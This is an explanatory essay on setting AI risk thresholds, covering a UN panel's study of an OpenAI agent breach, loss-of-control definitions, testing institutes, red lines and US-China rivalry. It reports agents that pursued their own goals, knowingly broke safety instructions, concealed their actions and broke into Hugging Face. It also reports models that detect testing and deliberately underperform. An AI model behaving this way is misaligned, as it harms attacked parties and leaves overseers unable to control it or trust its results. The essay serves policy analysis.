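The panel offers two explanations in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic security. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The first explanation calls for better isolation and monitoring, and the second calls for different training.

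There is good evidence that both weak security and the agents' goals were problems. The panel found failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response. Better isolation might have stopped this attack, but it would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. This matters because, according to the study quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, making a system more capable usually helps if it gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge, but can make the problem worse if it is pursuing the wrong goal, because it becomes better at finding loopholes.

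### A definition in words

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This has no unit or probability, but "reliably" still leaves a number for somebody to choose. Suppose that each agent obeys an order to stop 99.9% of the time, which sounds reliable. If 1,200 agents receive the order and fail independently, the chance that all of them stop is only

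$$0.999^{1200} \approx 0.30 .$$

Agents that coordinate would not fail independently, so the true figure could be much better or much worse. It is also unclear whether the breach met the definition, because OpenAI did not control the agents for several days but eventually stopped them. The panel treats the incident as a warning about one route to loss of control and does not call it a severe case.

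The definition applies to a system in operation, whereas compute and capability thresholds apply to one model at a time. The panel argues that the task of governance is moving from models to agents, and it had already said in its July report that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users. Five months before the breach, at a New Delhi session on the International AI Safety Report, Bengio had also named agents that work for long periods, hold passwords and interact with each other as an important new risk, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The breach therefore gave the panel an example of a change it already favoured.

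The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it says that stopping these agents does not prove that people will be able to stop more capable ones. This reasoning resembles the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone protection. However, the panel recommends no particular measure. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity and leaves the choice to decision-makers.

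### Who took it up

Newspapers stated the panel's message more firmly than the panel had. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* called the definition of loss of control a "practical threshold" and reported that AI safety must no longer be treated merely as a matter of corporate governance. The panel had only suggested that safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security as well. The IPCC's 2030 milestone became a deadline in much the same way, although the change here was smaller.

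UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the study the day it appeared and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. Two days later, the Associated Press reported, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI. The Council might well have wanted to hear from them even without the study, since the companies had disclosed the breach and similar ones during the summer.

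Governments also acted on the day of publication, but probably not because of it. Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

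Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders did not specify any thresholds. Their statement is not binding and does not ask for a pause. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, which relayed an interview with Politico. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped that the G7 and G20 would take up the idea.

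Crossing one of these thresholds would lead only to a meeting, which might make a threshold easier to accept. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had declared its model Astra Critical for cyberattacks. Under the leaders' proposal, an announcement like that could have brought governments together before the model's release. But Critical is OpenAI's own category, so the new institution would need a threshold that did not depend on one company's definition.

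### How a limit could still emerge

Governments could ask the panel to assess a limit that they had stated themselves. The IPCC wrote its 2018 report on 1.5 °C after such a request, and the UN panel has said it is ready for "new tasks as set by Member States". The panel could assess what it would take to keep the chance of a disaster that kills more than 1,000 people below one in 100,000 a year without endorsing that figure, but if governments asked what level of risk is acceptable, it would have to refuse or exceed its mandate. It might answer the first question by saying that nobody can tell, which would still be useful to know before writing the figure into a treaty.

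A panel could also describe what would happen at several levels and let governments choose. Since 2001, the IPCC has published a chart with coloured bars that darken as the temperature rises, to show how the risk to ecosystems, poor countries and so on increases. The chart doesn't mark any temperature as the limit. An AI panel could try something similar with the length of time that agents work without supervision. The figures here are invented:

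| Longest time without supervision | Serious break-ins expected per year |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1 |
| 1 day | 1 |
| 1 week | 10 |

If a government made the value judgement that one serious break-in a year is acceptable, it could use the panel's estimates to set a limit of one day.

Nobody can currently fill in such a table with real figures. Climate scientists can relate emissions to temperature, and temperature to many kinds of damage, whereas AI researchers have a handful of serious incidents and few agreed measurements. The International AI Safety Report discusses scenarios for AI development up to 2030, from a slowdown to rapid acceleration, but these describe AI's abilities and the report does not tie them to levels of risk. A panel's choice of scenarios would also influence policy. The IPCC's pathways helped make carbon removal look normal, and an AI panel that assessed only scenarios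 with better monitoring might do the same for monitoring.

Finally, governments could adopt a limit at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that the General Assembly created in the same resolution as the panel. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the panel's next annual report will inform the second meeting, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The Dialogue can't regulate or enforce anything, so a limit adopted there would be a political statement. Such statements can gain influence, as the 2 °C and 1.5 °C limits did when governments repeatedly endorsed them. But those governments started with figures that scientists and campaigners had discussed for years, and no AI figure has comparable support.

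### What national AI institutes measure

Governments also have their own testers. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, often before release, to see whether they can carry out cyberattacks, help with dangerous biology and chemistry, or copy themselves to other computers. It also measures how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards. In December 2025, it reported that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. The institute also built the 32-step simulated attack that Anterola and colleagues used for their cyber threshold.

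These results describe what a model did under certain conditions. The institute could report that Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in six of ten attempts, but the test did not determine whether six was too many. The UN panel gives a similar series for CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known software flaw. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The test would work equally well whether governments set a threshold at 50% or 80%.

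The international network of these institutes made this role explicit in late 2025, when it replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Keeping to measurement protects the institutes' credibility and probably their access, since companies might share less with a body that could block a release. But the institutes' choice of tests still influences future thresholds. A regulator looking for a threshold will start with abilities that somebody already measures, and the institutes have much better tests for hacking than for a slow loss of public trust.

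Test results may also be too low. The UN panel warns that some models can detect when they are being tested and may deliberately do badly. A threshold based on such a test would need a safety margin, and setting that margin would again require a judgement about how much risk to accept.

### Red lines

Campaigners who doubt that anyone can agree on a number have proposed prohibitions instead. Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. In it, more than 200 prominent people, including Bengio and several Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with strong means of enforcement. The organisers' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and letting systems copy themselves without human permission. Ressa and Bengio, both future chairs of the UN panel,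 therefore supported limits that the panel itself may not prescribe.

Red lines are easy to explain, and some already exist. The European Union has banned a short list of AI uses since February 2025, including social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it in unrelated settings. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

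Both examples prohibit a use of AI, which people can choose to avoid. Prohibiting a behaviour is harder because developers can't be sure how a model will behave. OpenAI, for example, did not choose to attack Hugging Face. Suppose that governments ban any AI system that breaks into computers without permission, and that tests show a model does so once in 10,000 runs. If its customers run it a million times a year, it will break in about 100 times. A regulator who bans the model needs to decide what lower rate would be acceptable, since no test can establish a rate of zero. A red line on behaviour therefore becomes a risk threshold as soon as somebody has to enforce it, a difficulty that red lines on use mostly avoid.

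Governments do not appear to have reached the agreement that the campaign wanted by December 2026. The leaders' call in September came closest. It says AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but lists no prohibited uses or behaviours. The deadline was probably unrealistic. Even the climate treaty of 1992, which sets no numerical limit on warming, took more than a year of formal negotiation, and formal talks on AI red lines do not appear to have begun.

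### Is AI too fast for panels?

The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Ten months separate its first report from the Dialogue in May 2027. At those rates, the length of the tasks will have grown by a factor of between

$$2^{10/7} \approx 2.7 \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{10/4} \approx 5.7 .$$

The July report is already dated. Its main example of dangerous hacking ability was Anthropic's Mythos, and two months later OpenAI rated Astra as Critical.

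But panels can work faster than the IPCC. The United Nations describes its panel as "designed to move with the technology". Its members first met in March 2026, published their report in July and finished their study of the breach about ten weeks after it happened. The IPCC delivered its 1.5 °C report nearly three years after the request.

Rapid AI progress also makes some limits outdated sooner than others. A compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, and a capability threshold can be overtaken within months. A limit on the yearly chance of a disaster lasts longer, because better models change the estimated risk but not how much harm people will accept. That estimate would need constant revision, though, which a panel that reports once a year could not provide alone.

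### Rivalry between the United States and China

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so a limit that neither country accepted would cover very few of them. The United States has been hostile to the UN's role. In February 2026, it voted against appointing the panel's members, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. According to *Time*, it also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report.

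Rivalry has been less of an obstacle to assessment. The UN panel has two members each from the United States and China and one from Russia, and they agreed on a report that criticises developers' control over their own thresholds. Cold War rivals also cooperated on acid rain, but they all stood to gain from cuts in their neighbours' emissions. American and Chinese leaders may each believe they would gain more by staying ahead.

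The United States and China share an interest in avoiding AI accidents that cross borders. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. This is far from a common limit, but telling each other about incidents would begin to give them the evidence needed to set one. Other countries also have some leverage. The European Union can already restrict access to its market, so it could apply a limit to American and Chinese models sold there without either government's agreement.
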